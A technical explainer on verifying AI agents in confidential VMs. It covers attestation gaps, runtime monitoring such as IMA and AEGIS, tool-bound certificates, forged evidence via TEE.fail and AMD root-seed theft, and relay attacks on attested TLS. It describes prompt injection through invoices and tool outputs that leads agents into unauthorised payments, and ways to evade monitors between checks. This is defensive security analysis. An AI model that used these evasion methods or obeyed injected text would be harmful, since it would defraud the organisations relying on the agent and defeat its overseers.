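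| Input | Treatment | Job of the measured code |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt fetched at startup | Measure | Record the prompt's hash before using it, or refuse any prompt without an approved hash |
| Tool servers | Restrict | Connect only to listed servers and check their keys |
| Feature flags (switches that an operator can change remotely) | Restrict | Accept only listed flags and values |
| Remote commands | Restrict or remove | Accept a short list of commands and offer no general command line |
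| Stored memory | Treat as hostile | Detect outside edits and don't let saved notes override limits |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Treat as hostile | Enforce limits on the agent's actions whatever the text contains |

Checking a fetched prompt protects the agent only if a failed check stops the agent from starting. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's check on private files, which include the model weights, could fail silently. Meta has since changed the startup sequence so that the main server won't start if the check fails.

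Some measured files look like data but can contain code, so they need closer inspection. WhatsApp's servers originally loaded model weights from *pickle* files, a Python format that can run code when loaded. The weights' hashes were in the log, but the auditors warned that reviewers could miss malicious code hidden in them. Meta adopted vLLM, a serving engine that doesn't load pickle files.

Restricting an agent to a listed tool server doesn't control what that server sends. If the agent downloads its tool descriptions from the server at startup, the server's owner can change part of the agent's prompt without changing the hash. The developer can prevent this by keeping an approved copy of the descriptions in the measured image, but still has to treat the results of tool calls as hostile.

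Documents are harder to handle. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that files, web pages and user input can all influence what an agent does. A program can reject a document that is too long or has the wrong format, but an invoice containing the sentence "pay the new account below" can pass both checks. The measured software therefore has to limit the damage. For example, the payment tool could block payments to any account that isn't on the company's supplier list, even if the model tries to make one.

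Stored memory is hard to verify because it is supposed to change. Encrypting the disk may not be enough to protect it, as Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reports flaws in several systems that did this. LUKS2, a common format for encrypted disks, was meant for PCs and servers whose disks might be stolen, and it isn't always secure when an attacker can modify the disk while the system is in use. Trail of Bits knew of no real attacks, but it advised verifiers to reject software versions from before the fix, which they can identify from the measurements.

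### dstack's list of permitted variables

dstack, the container system whose compose file enters the hash at startup, restricts environment variables with a list in that file called `allowed_envs`. The developer encrypts the variables before handing them to the host. As zkSecurity describes, the virtual machine decrypts them, keeps only those whose names are on the list, and applies a basic format check to the values.

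The host can't add `LD_PRELOAD` unless the developer has listed it, but the hash doesn't cover the values of listed variables. The developer can therefore change a database password stored in a listed variable without needing a new approval. However, if a listed variable holds the system prompt, a matching hash gives no assurance about the agent's instructions.

The encryption hides the values from the host, but the procedure zkSecurity describes doesn't authenticate whoever encrypted them. A host that obtained the application's public key could apparently encrypt its own values and substitute them.

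A verifier also has to find out what each variable on the list does. Phala's *set secure environment variables* documents three variables that configure root access, which gives full control of the virtual machine. A startup script applies them, then deletes them from the environment, so the application's containers can't see them. If the list permits one of these variables, the compose hash is the same whether or not someone has used it to give themselves root access.

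The list also doesn't cover `.user-config`, an optional file that dstack can pass to the application from a folder on the host. The startup events that zkSecurity lists for RTMR3 include the compose hash but no hash of this file. If the accounts agent read its payment limit from `.user-config` and its code didn't check the value, the host could raise the limit without changing any of those measurements.

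Google's Confidential Space uses a similar list. According to Google Cloud's *launch policies*, one setting lists the environment variables an operator may override, and another lists the directories where the operator may attach storage.

### The cost of measuring everything

Measuring more could close these gaps, but harmless changes would then also produce new hashes. For example, Meyer explains that the ACPI tables in Contrast depend on a virtual machine's memory, number of processors and devices. If a company rents machines in six memory sizes, with four processor counts and two sets of devices, the same software could produce 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 different tables, and a verifier that measured them would need 48 reference values. With a sandbox, the tables can stay outside the hash and one value is enough. Fixing the expected table, as Meta did, is easier for a company that runs its own servers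 and can keep them alike.

If the developer edits the accounts agent's prompt twice a day, the company has to approve more than 700 new hashes a year, even though perhaps none of the edits is malicious. Its staff may start approving hashes without reading the edits, or set the verifier to log mismatches and let the agent run anyway, and either would let an attacker's change through.

Updates can disrupt an agent if its keys depend on the hash. According to *Portrait of a TEE*, dstack generates keys that are specific to the compose file's hash. If a small edit to that file gave the agent a new disk key, the agent could not read its saved data until someone migrated the data. Tying the keys to dstack's application ID, which stays the same across updates, would avoid this. But a malicious update could then obtain the old keys, unless the key service also checked the new compose hash.

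Leaving changeable data out of the hash is also risky. WhatsApp left out a settings disk containing data that differs between machines, such as network addresses and certificates, and the host could use that disk to break into the runtime.

A developer can often get both coverage and stability by measuring a rule instead of a value. Suppose the accounts agent's measured code caps payments at €500 and lets the company's finance staff set any lower limit. The staff can change that limit every day without changing the hash. Raising the cap to €5,000 requires changing the code, which causes a mismatch that the company should investigate.

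## Does the hash still hold once the agent is running?

A matching hash shows that the machine loaded the approved software, but the software in memory may change afterward. A launch measurement can't reveal the change, because the processor took it before the agent started. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use (TOCTOU).

A nonce doesn't close the gap. Suppose the clerk's company checks the accounts agent twice in one morning:

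| Time | Event | Recorded hash | Software in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The machine measures the agent and starts it | Approved | Approved |
| 09:05 | The company sends a nonce and receives a valid quote | Approved | Approved |
| 09:40 | An attacker exploits a bug in the invoice reader and overwrites the payment function in memory | Approved | Altered |
| 10:00 | The company sends a new nonce and receives a new valid quote | Approved | Altered |
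| 10:01 | The company sends an invoice, and the altered function pays the attacker | Approved | Altered |

The second quote is new but contains an hour-old measurement. The nonce proves only that the processor signed the quote after the company requested it. In the draft internet standard *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation*, Tschofenig (2026) explains that fresh evidence contains the current nonce, but its other claims may be older. For example, a bootloader's measurement normally changes only when someone updates the bootloader.

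*Remote Attestation* lists nonces as the usual countermeasure to TOCTOU attacks. In the timeline, however, the processor signs a new quote over the old measurement, so the attacker doesn't need to resend an old quote.

### Why agents widen the gap

A web server may run the same files for months, but an agent can work on one task for hours and often changes its environment as part of the job. To read an unusual invoice, the accounts agent might install a package, write a script that uses it, save the script for next time and add a note about the supplier to its memory. None of this is an attack, but the agent then depends on files that didn't exist when the machine took its measurements.

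Some agents are designed to add to their own code as they run. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes coding agents that keep a library of programs they have written. For each task, the agent searches the library for similar programs, then either reuses one or writes a new one and stores it. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, introduced the method, and *EVOMAL* lists Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the products that now use it. Two such agents can start with the same hash and run different code after a week of different tasks.

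Coding agents also treat files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as standing instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that a malicious add-on can write to these files, and that the agent can't tell the add-on's entries from the user's. Deleting the add-on doesn't remove its entries.

An agent may be able to change its own settings. In versions of the code editor Cursor before 1.3.9, text that the agent read could lead it to create a settings file without the user's approval and so run an attacker's code, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025). Cursor's program files could have stayed the same, so their hashes could still have matched.

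### Fixing files in place, or logging them

The simplest remedy is to make the agent's programs read-only. Linux's dm-verity can do this for a whole disk, and the protection lasts as long as the machine runs. But the agent still needs somewhere to write, and dm-verity doesn't cover that storage or the copies of programs already in memory.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies a similar rule to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for particular tasks. A loaded skill can't change for the rest of the session. If the agent tries to edit one, a person has to approve or refuse the edit, and a log records the decision with hashes of the skill before and after. An approved edit produces a new skill that must be verified again before the next session.

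Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the agent's whole set of tools before a session and including it in the TEE's first measurement. A verifier would then know that nobody had altered the tools since their developers signed them, and that the agent had no others. The tools might still be dangerous in combination. An accounts agent with one approved tool for reading suppliers' bank details and another for sending email could leak those details by email.

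If files have to change while the agent is running, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can log the hash of each file its policy covers when a program opens or runs it. When the accounts agent runs a new script, the next attestation quote can therefore reflect that script's hash.

This log can't guarantee a file's current state, according to Keylime. If IMA measures the prompt file at 09:00, someone edits it at 09:40, and no program has read it since, the latest entry still contains the old hash. IMA does record a violation if one program opens a measured file for writing while another has it open for reading, as the Linux kernel's *ima* change notes explain. A verifier then knows that the earlier hash may be out of date, but not what the file now contains.

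IMA does not log files outside its policy. In February 2025, Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, told IMA's developers that the log may not show everything that has run. He pointed out that Keylime's policies can ignore whole directories and IMA's can exclude whole filesystems. If the agent saves its scripts in one of these directories or filesystems, a verifier may never learn that they ran.

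IMA can also easily miss system prompts, instruction files and saved notes, which are often plain text. *PDRIMA* (2025) mentions USIM, a separate tool that other researchers built to measure text files outside IMA's coverage. A broader policy can include these files, but code that the model writes and passes straight to a Python interpreter may never become a file for IMA to measure.

Covering more files also causes more false alarms. *PRA-TLS* cites experiments with Keylime and IMA in which unexpected operating system updates made attestation fail. The same experiments revealed five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection. Automatically generated policies reduce these problems, but the verifier still has to monitor the machine continuously. IMA and the systems that extend it depend on an uncompromised kernel, as *PDRIMA* points out, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can stop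 IMA from recording anything.

In a confidential virtual machine, the agent's measured software can extend a runtime register before loading each new tool. Later quotes reflect the tool, even if the agent unloads it. This works only for changes that pass through the measured loader. The attacker at 09:40 wrote directly to memory, so the loader did not record the change. The verifier also needs an approved value for each new tool, which is hard to supply if the agent has just written the tool.

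### Checking more often

A verifier can ask for new evidence throughout the run. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a system in which Keylime regularly collects quotes and the IMA log. Keylime could detect a violation in under a second and then isolate the server by revoking its disk and network keys. IMA caused no noticeable slowdown even while the machine compiled the Linux kernel, which involves opening and running many files.

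The policy in that test covered every file that ran, but of the files that programs only read, it covered just those the administrator account opened. An agent running under an ordinary account could have read an edited prompt without leaving an entry.

If a verifier checks every *T* seconds and takes *d* seconds to evaluate the result, a detectable change that happens at a random moment goes unnoticed for *T*/2 + *d* seconds on average. With one check a minute and one second to evaluate each result, the average is 31 seconds. An agent that pays an invoice every ten seconds would make about three payments in that time.

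Frequent checks are practical, but they detect changes only in what is measured. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which describes an anti-cheat system for games, reports that both that system and Keylime can repeat an attestation in under three seconds. Neither system inspects memory while programs run, so neither would detect the attack in the timeline.

Even a verifier that could hash the memory might miss an attacker who restored the original code before each check. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) solves this with hardware that stores the time of the last change to the measured memory. To confirm that nothing has changed since time t<sub>0</sub>, the verifier checks that the hash matches the approved one and that the stored time is earlier than t<sub>0</sub>. Restoring the original code also updates the stored time, which reveals the attack. The design is for small embedded devices.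 On a server, it would suit only the memory that holds program code, because an agent's working data changes constantly.

Agent Trust Infrastructure, the system built by Nguyen and Husain, checks the model, tools and prompt just before it calls the model, which leaves less time for them to change after the check. But if the agent passes the request to agents in another office or organisation, the system doesn't check those agents again.

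Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a change that a later check can detect. If the accounts agent's payment credential expires after five minutes, the agent has to pass another check to get a new one. An attacker who altered a logged file would have at most five minutes to use the old credential, but one who altered only the memory could keep renewing the credential because the check would not detect the change.

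### Binding an agent's tools to its certificate

An agent's certificate usually says who holds a key, so it stays valid when the agent gains a tool. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that stops working when the tools change. It extends X.509, the certificate format that websites use, with a hash of the agent's tool list:

H<sub>cert</sub> = SHA-256(name, version, code hash and permissions of every tool)

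When the agent asks to use a credential, the verifier takes four steps:

1. It checks the signatures that link the agent's certificate to a trusted root.
2. It hashes the current tool list and compares the result with H<sub>cert</sub>.
3. It checks that the certificate allows access to a credential this sensitive.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

If the accounts agent adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, its key and main program stay the same, but the hash of its tool list changes. The agent then loses access to its payment credential until a person or organisation authorises the new list.

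The hash deliberately leaves out conversations and saved memories. Zhou reasons that tools determine which actions an agent can take, while conversations and memories influence which of those actions it chooses and change too often to require a new certificate each time. The certificate also names the model, but it has no field for the system prompt, so it would stay valid if someone edited the prompt.

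Zhou tested the system on a team of five agents that made real calls to Claude models. It detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool and a tool with altered code. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs access, detected none. The system raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, which is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3.3%. The checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute.

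Real attackers may do better than the staged ones. Zhou acknowledges that nine further attacks, which were automated tests of the algorithms, don't measure resistance to real attackers. When malicious text was hidden in a tool's output, the attack succeeded, and the system's records only helped to trace afterwards where the text had entered.

The design assumes that certificate issuers are honest and uncompromised. The verifier also has to get the current tool list from a component that the host can't control. A proxy that handles every tool call could help, and Zhou built one as a demonstration, but the proxy would also need protection. Support for TPMs and TEEs is left to future work.

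For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash. A tool that runs arbitrary code leaves a bigger gap, because the certificate shows that the agent can run code but not which code it runs. An accounts agent with such a tool could write and run a new program every hour under the same certificate.

Frequent updates are a further difficulty. Zhou estimates that ten tools updated weekly would require about 520 certificate operations a year, and suggests automatic renewal or certificates that accept a range of versions. Accepting a range saves work, but it could admit a poisoned update like the agent-framework packages of November 2026.

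### When every file is correct

An attacker who exploits a bug in a running program may not need to change any file or add any code. A running program keeps addresses in memory that determine which instruction comes next. An attacker who uses a bug to overwrite one of these addresses can make the program run pieces of its own code in an order its developers never intended. In the accounts agent, the payment tool might skip the check on the amount and send the money. Every instruction belongs to the approved program, so even a hash of the code in memory would match. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) gives this as the reason conventional attestation misses such attacks.

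Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2004, when Haldar and colleagues proposed attesting higher-level properties of a program instead of only its code. In 2009, Kil and colleagues argued that attestation should cover properties that change during a run. *Control-flow attestation*, which *C-FLAT* (2016) developed for embedded devices, applies this idea to the path a program takes through its code. In the most detailed version, the device logs every jump and signs the log together with the verifier's nonce and a hash of the program. The verifier then checks that the program's structure allows each jump, so it would detect a jump past the payment check. *ReCFA* (2021) credits a later scheme, ScaRR, with extending the method to complex systems.

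*C-FLAT* doesn't cover attacks that change only data. If an attacker overwrote the €500 payment limit in memory with €50,000, the program would compare the amount with the limit as usual, follow a permitted path and pay. Some later schemes also attest data inputs, which would help if the attacker had to change one of those inputs.

Malicious text can redirect an agent without exploiting a software bug. When a model reads an invoice with hidden instructions, the serving engine runs the same code as for an ordinary invoice, and only the numbers it calculates differ. The model may then produce a correctly formatted call to the approved payment tool, which the agent's software carries out as designed. The file hashes and the control-flow log can both be correct even though the payment went to the attacker.

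### Attesting the agent's actions

If neither the files nor the path through the code reveals the attack, a verifier can examine the agent's actions. In April 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* listed attestation of agents' actions as a gap. In July 2026, *Proof of Execution* proposed recording an agent's authorisation and actions together, so that a verifier could confirm that the run stayed within its permitted scope.

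*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AEGIS in November for agents on shared scientific supercomputers. AEGIS gives each agent a signed profile of the files, network addresses, tools, computing resources and data flows its job requires. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the job description. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's ID so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

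A collector on each machine monitors the agent's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, connecting to a network address or starting a program. By default, it sends a signed record every second to a central verifier, which compares the record with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to files, suspend the job, or end it and revoke the agent's credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because one agent might leave data in a shared folder for another to send out.

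Li and colleagues tested four attacks, including instructions planted in shared data and a compromised tool. AEGIS detected each one in all three trials. Because the attacks began halfway through a reporting interval, the median delay was about half the interval:

| Reporting interval | Median delay before detection | Verifier's processor use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.439% |
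| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

At the default setting, between 50 and 519 bytes left the machine before AEGIS detected the leak. That is a small part of a scientific dataset, but 50 bytes can hold a password or a bank account number. AEGIS detects violations after they happen, so the accounts agent could complete a forbidden payment before AEGIS stopped the agent.

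In a separate controlled test, AEGIS detected only three of the four attacks with its list of known malicious phrases turned off, which is the default setting. Conventional tools detected at most two. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions, but that is a small sample, since a busy agent might take that many in a few minutes.

AEGIS assumes that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler are trustworthy. A launch measurement could support part of this assumption by showing that the machine started with the approved kernel and collector, but an attacker might still alter them later.

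AEGIS can't flag an action that the profile permits. The accounts agent's profile has to allow the payment tool and its network address. If a malicious invoice only changes the account number, the agent opens the same files, uses the same tool and connects to the same address as it would for a legitimate payment.

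## Can the evidence be forged, replayed or borrowed from another machine?

An operator who can produce false evidence doesn't need to keep changes out of the measurements. Suppose the accounts agent's operator has swapped the payment tool, so the machine's true hash no longer matches the approved one. The operator could forge evidence by signing the approved hash with a stolen hardware key, replay evidence recorded before the swap, or relay the company's request to an unaltered machine and return that machine's answer. Forgery violates the condition that the hardware's signing keys are secret, while replay and relay violate the condition that the evidence is fresh and belongs to this connection.

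### TEE.fail

In the October 2025 paper *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that they could extract a signing key from an Intel server with up-to-date firmware. They placed a device between the processor and a memory module and recorded the traffic. The equipment, mostly second-hand, cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

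An Intel quote depends on a chain of keys. Intel certifies a key unique to each machine, that key certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the quote. Chuang and colleagues obtained one machine's unique key, which let them certify their own attestation key and sign any measurements they liked without a TEE. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) points out that even a computer with another company's processor could then pass as a protected Intel machine. A verifier who ran every check would find a valid certificate chain, a current patch level, a fresh nonce and the approved hash.

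The memory of a confidential virtual machine is encrypted, so the device recorded only ciphertext. However, the encryption is *deterministic*. While the machine keeps the same encryption key, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Someone watching the traffic can't decrypt it but can recognise repeats. If they also know which values a program is likely to store, they can match each ciphertext to its value. Software that creates digital signatures often reads from a small table of known values, and the private key determines which entry it reads next. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key from a single signing operation by recognising these entries.

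Adding a value that changes with every write would prevent this, because the same data would look different each time. Intel's older SGX technology for PCs used such a value. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server version dropped it to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. They expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in current processors.

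AMD's processors also use deterministic encryption. On its recent Zen 5 chips, AMD added a feature that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a device on the memory bus can still read it. Chuang and colleagues used such a device to recover signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. The damage is more limited than on Intel because the attack didn't extract the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. That key belongs to a separate secure processor.

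TEE.fail followed two similar attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, which worked on third-generation Intel Xeon servers with the older DDR4 memory. Like TEE.fail, Wiretap recognises repeated ciphertexts. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the second. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the newer attack extends Wiretap to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6.

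### Why the chip makers call it out of scope

Intel said that TEE.fail didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Both companies designed their server TEEs for data centres, where the operator is supposed to keep attackers away from the hardware. Their memory encryption does protect against some physical attacks, such as removing a memory module and reading it. The exclusion applies to active tampering with a running machine, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues explain in *Proof of Cloud* (2025).

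This position makes sense for customers who trust the data centre and only want protection from its software. It is much less useful to people who chose a TEE so that they wouldn't have to trust the operator. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system, uses Intel TDX and handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. Some other cryptocurrency networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is.

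Chip makers have contributed to the confusion. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that they don't prominently display the exclusion of physical attacks, and that they promote TEEs for servers in remote locations, where physical access is one of the main threats. A company renting an accounts agent could read that the agent's memory is encrypted and conclude that the operator can't access it.

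### AMD's version-bound keys

A stolen signing key is especially damaging if it stays valid after the manufacturer fixes the flaw that exposed it. This was a problem in AMD's first version of SEV, where each chip signed its reports with one fixed key and the firmware version was only a number in the report. An operator could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and sign reports that listed the latest version.

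SEV-SNP gives each firmware version its own key. The chip holds a secret *root seed* in fuses set at the factory, and its first boot code hashes the seed repeatedly to produce a separate secret for each version. Version numbers run from 0 to 255. For a single piece of firmware, the rule is:

s<sub>255</sub> = root seed

s<sub>v−1</sub> = *H*(s<sub>v</sub>)

Version 20 of the firmware receives s<sub>20</sub>, the result of hashing the seed 235 times. It can compute the secret for version 12 by hashing eight more times, but version 12 can't compute the secret for version 20 because that would require reversing the hash. An attacker who breaks version 12 can therefore sign only as version 12 or older, and a verifier that requires version 20 will reject the report. The real design repeats this for several layers of firmware and the processor's microcode.

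All of this depends on the root seed. Anyone who has the seed can compute the secret for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet.

### The root seed of first-generation SEV-SNP chips

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes a software-only attack that recovered the root seed from an AMD EPYC "Milan" processor, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. In 2021, other researchers had extracted such seeds by disturbing the chip's power supply, which generally meant opening the server. The new attack requires fully controlling the host's software and replacing the firmware stored on the motherboard. An administrator can do both remotely.

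The attack combines two weaknesses. In the first part, MilanLaunchy, Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, without technical details, to run their own code on the secure processor. That code could not read the fuses directly because the chip blocks reads after it starts, but the fuses' protection was incomplete in other ways. In the second part, BadFuse, they used this weakness to recover the seed, which let them sign valid reports for any firmware version.

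AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. It lists these processors:

| Processor | AMD's response |
|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | Mitigated from firmware release MilanPI 1.0.0.3 |
| EPYC 7003 Embedded | Mitigated from EmbMilanPI 1.0.0.1 |
| Ryzen Threadripper PRO 59x5WX | Prevent unauthorised changes to the stored firmware |

The Threadripper chips don't have version-bound keys, so the danger for their owners is that someone installs malicious firmware. Shen and Qin recovered the seed only on Milan. They reported BadFuse to AMD in April, and AMD replied that it saw no need to act because an attacker must use MilanLaunchy first.

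Current firmware blocks MilanLaunchy, but that is little reassurance to a remote verifier, because the person who controls the machine chooses which firmware it runs. Shen and Qin point out that AMD can't change the chip's first boot code after manufacture, and that this code doesn't refuse old firmware. AMD introduced version-bound keys to protect verifiers when an operator goes back to a vulnerable version, but an operator who goes back once and takes the root seed can then sign reports that appear to come from the latest version.

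A verifier can't detect a report forged with a stolen seed by checking the patch level. It can refuse all Milan processors, or accept only particular chips whose history it trusts. Each chip has its own seed, so stealing one doesn't let an attacker forge reports from another chip.

Shen and Qin suggest several changes for future chips, including write protection for the fuses that hold the seed. AMD could also include a hash of the firmware itself in the key, so that malicious firmware with a high version number would get a different key. But two releases with the same version number would then have different keys, and newer firmware could no longer reproduce the keys of older versions, which some customers need when they roll back an update.

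### Replayed evidence

An attacker can replay an old report that the verifier still accepts without having a signing key. The WhatsApp audit found that replay was possible (TOB-WAPI-7) because the server's reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the phone.

An old report is of little use to an attacker without the private key of the machine it describes. Trail of Bits considers an attacker who breaks into an approved virtual machine once and copies both the report and the keys for its encrypted connections. Normally the keys for one connection expose only that connection. Without a check that the report was recent, the attacker could have set up a fake server anywhere in the world, presented the old report to every phone that connected, and gained permanent access to users' messages from a single break-in.

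Meta now includes a random number from the phone in every report. The phone already generates this number when it opens an encrypted connection, so the change didn't require an extra message.

The audit's patch-level flaw, TOB-WAPI-8, arose because the phone read the patch level from a field that the firmware fills in. An attacker who controlled vulnerable firmware could enter a higher number.

Version-bound keys let a verifier check the number. AMD issues a separate certificate for the key of each patch level, and the certificate states the level. Old firmware can put a false number in its report, but it can't obtain the newer key to sign the report. WhatsApp now takes the patch level from AMD's certificate and compares it with a minimum set in the app's source code. On a Milan chip with a stolen root seed, this check would not detect the forgery, because the attacker could compute the newer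 key.

### A genuine machine that answers for another

In a *relay attack*, the attacker forwards the company's nonce to an approved machine and presents that machine's evidence as its own. The usual defence is to include the machine's public key *K* in the evidence, but this works only as long as the matching private key stays secret.

Most encrypted connections on the internet use a protocol called TLS. A connection starts with a *handshake*, in which the client chooses a secret number x and sends g<sup>x</sup>, and the server chooses y and sends g<sup>y</sup>. Both can then compute g<sup>xy</sup>, but someone who sees only the two messages can't. Both sides derive their encryption keys from this shared secret. The server signs the exchange with the private key that belongs to *K*, which shows the client whose g<sup>y</sup> it received.

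An attacker with that private key can choose a new number, sign it as the genuine server would, and establish a shared secret with the client. If the client asks for evidence with a fresh nonce, the genuine machine will supply it, and the evidence will contain *K* as expected. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker can then read each request, pass it to the real service and return the real answer. The clerk would see the invoice processed correctly even though the attacker had read it.

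### CVE-2026-33697

Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden analysed this problem with ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks on mathematical models of protocols. Their work led to CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during the handshake and reports that all are vulnerable to relay attacks.

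The analysis asked whether each method ties the evidence to three secrets of the connection: the shared secret g<sup>xy</sup>, the key that protects the client's handshake messages, and the key that protects the data sent afterwards. An August version of the draft, by Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), gives these results:

| Value included in the evidence | Shared secret | Handshake key | Data key |
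|---|---|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS message | No | No | No |
| Separate attestation nonce | No | No | No |
| "Early exporter", a value that TLS derives during the handshake | Yes | No | No |
| Server's public key | No | No | No |
| Nonce and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| Nonce and server's public key | No | No | No |
| Nonce, early exporter and server's public key | Yes | No | No |
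| Method proposed by the researchers | Yes | Yes | No |

The data key matters most to the clerk's company, because it protects the invoice. Even the researchers' own method doesn't tie the evidence to that key, and they think perhaps no method confined to the handshake can do so without further assumptions.

Verifiers usually check a nonce (a random number from the client) together with the server's public key. Several products relied on this check, including Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, and Contrast, the Kubernetes system that was also vulnerable to BadAML. The draft's August version lists Meta's Private Processing under the nonce, which Meta had added to stop replay. By September, the draft described an updated Meta specification that uses both the nonce and the public key, and still listed it as vulnerable.

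Vendors have responded differently:

- Cocos AI published its first advisory in March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected and says that no patch existed when the entry appeared. A redesign in version 0.7.0 had not removed the weakness.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group archived its experimental implementation in July. The authors of a related internet draft withdrew it the next day.
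- Privasys archived the vulnerable method in two of its libraries in September and moved to checking evidence after the handshake.
- Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, published advisories in July and August. The September draft names Contrast and Meta's AI as the remaining vulnerable implementations.

### How serious is the relay problem?

The attacker must first extract a private key from the protected machine. NVD lists three possible routes: physical access, flaws in how processors execute instructions ahead of time, and side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing. Sardar and colleagues add that a key may be predictable from the start, citing a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors where an instruction for generating random numbers could return poor values while indicating success. They don't claim that anyone has broken a particular attested connection this way.

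Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the flaw affects one way of binding evidence to a connection and doesn't mean that confidential computing is broken. Anjuna sells an alternative design, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the technical point is fair because the attack doesn't forge a signature or alter a measurement.

Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in the field, partly because the attack on it has a higher severity score than other known attacks. This comparison isn't very informative, because TEE.fail lets an attacker forge every measurement but has no score, since the chip makers treat physical attacks as out of scope.

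The damage from a leaked key depends on how long the server uses it. If a service handles 10,000 connections a day and replaces its key once a week, one leak could expose up to 70,000 connections. If the evidence instead depended on a new secret for each connection, leaking one secret would expose only that connection.

### Checking after the handshake

To prevent relay attacks, Sardar and colleagues recommend finishing the handshake before exchanging the evidence. The evidence can then include a value derived from the secrets of the completed connection. A relay attack involves two connections with different secrets, one from the client to the attacker and one from the attacker to the genuine machine. The genuine machine's evidence would contain a value from the second connection, which wouldn't match the value the client derives from the first.

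Sardar and colleagues believe that checking the evidence after the handshake can bind it to the data key, and they give an internet draft, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, as an example. Trail of Bits recommended the same draft after its WhatsApp audit. Checking after the handshake also suits agents that run for hours, because the client can repeat the check on the same connection.

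Gu and colleagues propose TLSLatch, which has the machine attest that its current g<sup>y</sup> came from inside the protected environment. A program on the client blocks outgoing data until this check succeeds, so existing applications don't need changes. They tested it on a server with confidential virtual machines from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. For 1 KB requests, it took 57% to 66% less time than an existing system that nests one encrypted connection inside another.

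*PRA-TLS* checks directly that two protected programs are on the same machine. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key derived from the machine's hardware, and the other has to decrypt it. Both derive the same key if they run on the same machine, but if an attacker forwards the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

All these methods assume that the attacker can't forge the evidence. An attacker who steals a machine key with TEE.fail can sign any nonce, any public key and any value from any connection.

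### Borrowed evidence from a graphics chip

Chuang and colleagues also forged the processor's evidence and presented it with a genuine NVIDIA report from a graphics chip in a different computer. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that this was possible because NVIDIA's reports don't identify the virtual machine that is using the chip.

The researchers used this attack against two applications built on dstack, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that provides an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. If the accounts agent ran on such a machine, the machine's operator could read every invoice and edit the prompt, and the company would still receive valid reports for both chips.

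Omega's design, in which the processor signs a hash of the graphics chip's report, wouldn't protect against someone who can forge the processor's signature. The signature is useful because a genuine, measured program has checked the connection to the graphics chip. A forger can skip that check and add the hash of any report.

### Proving where the machine is

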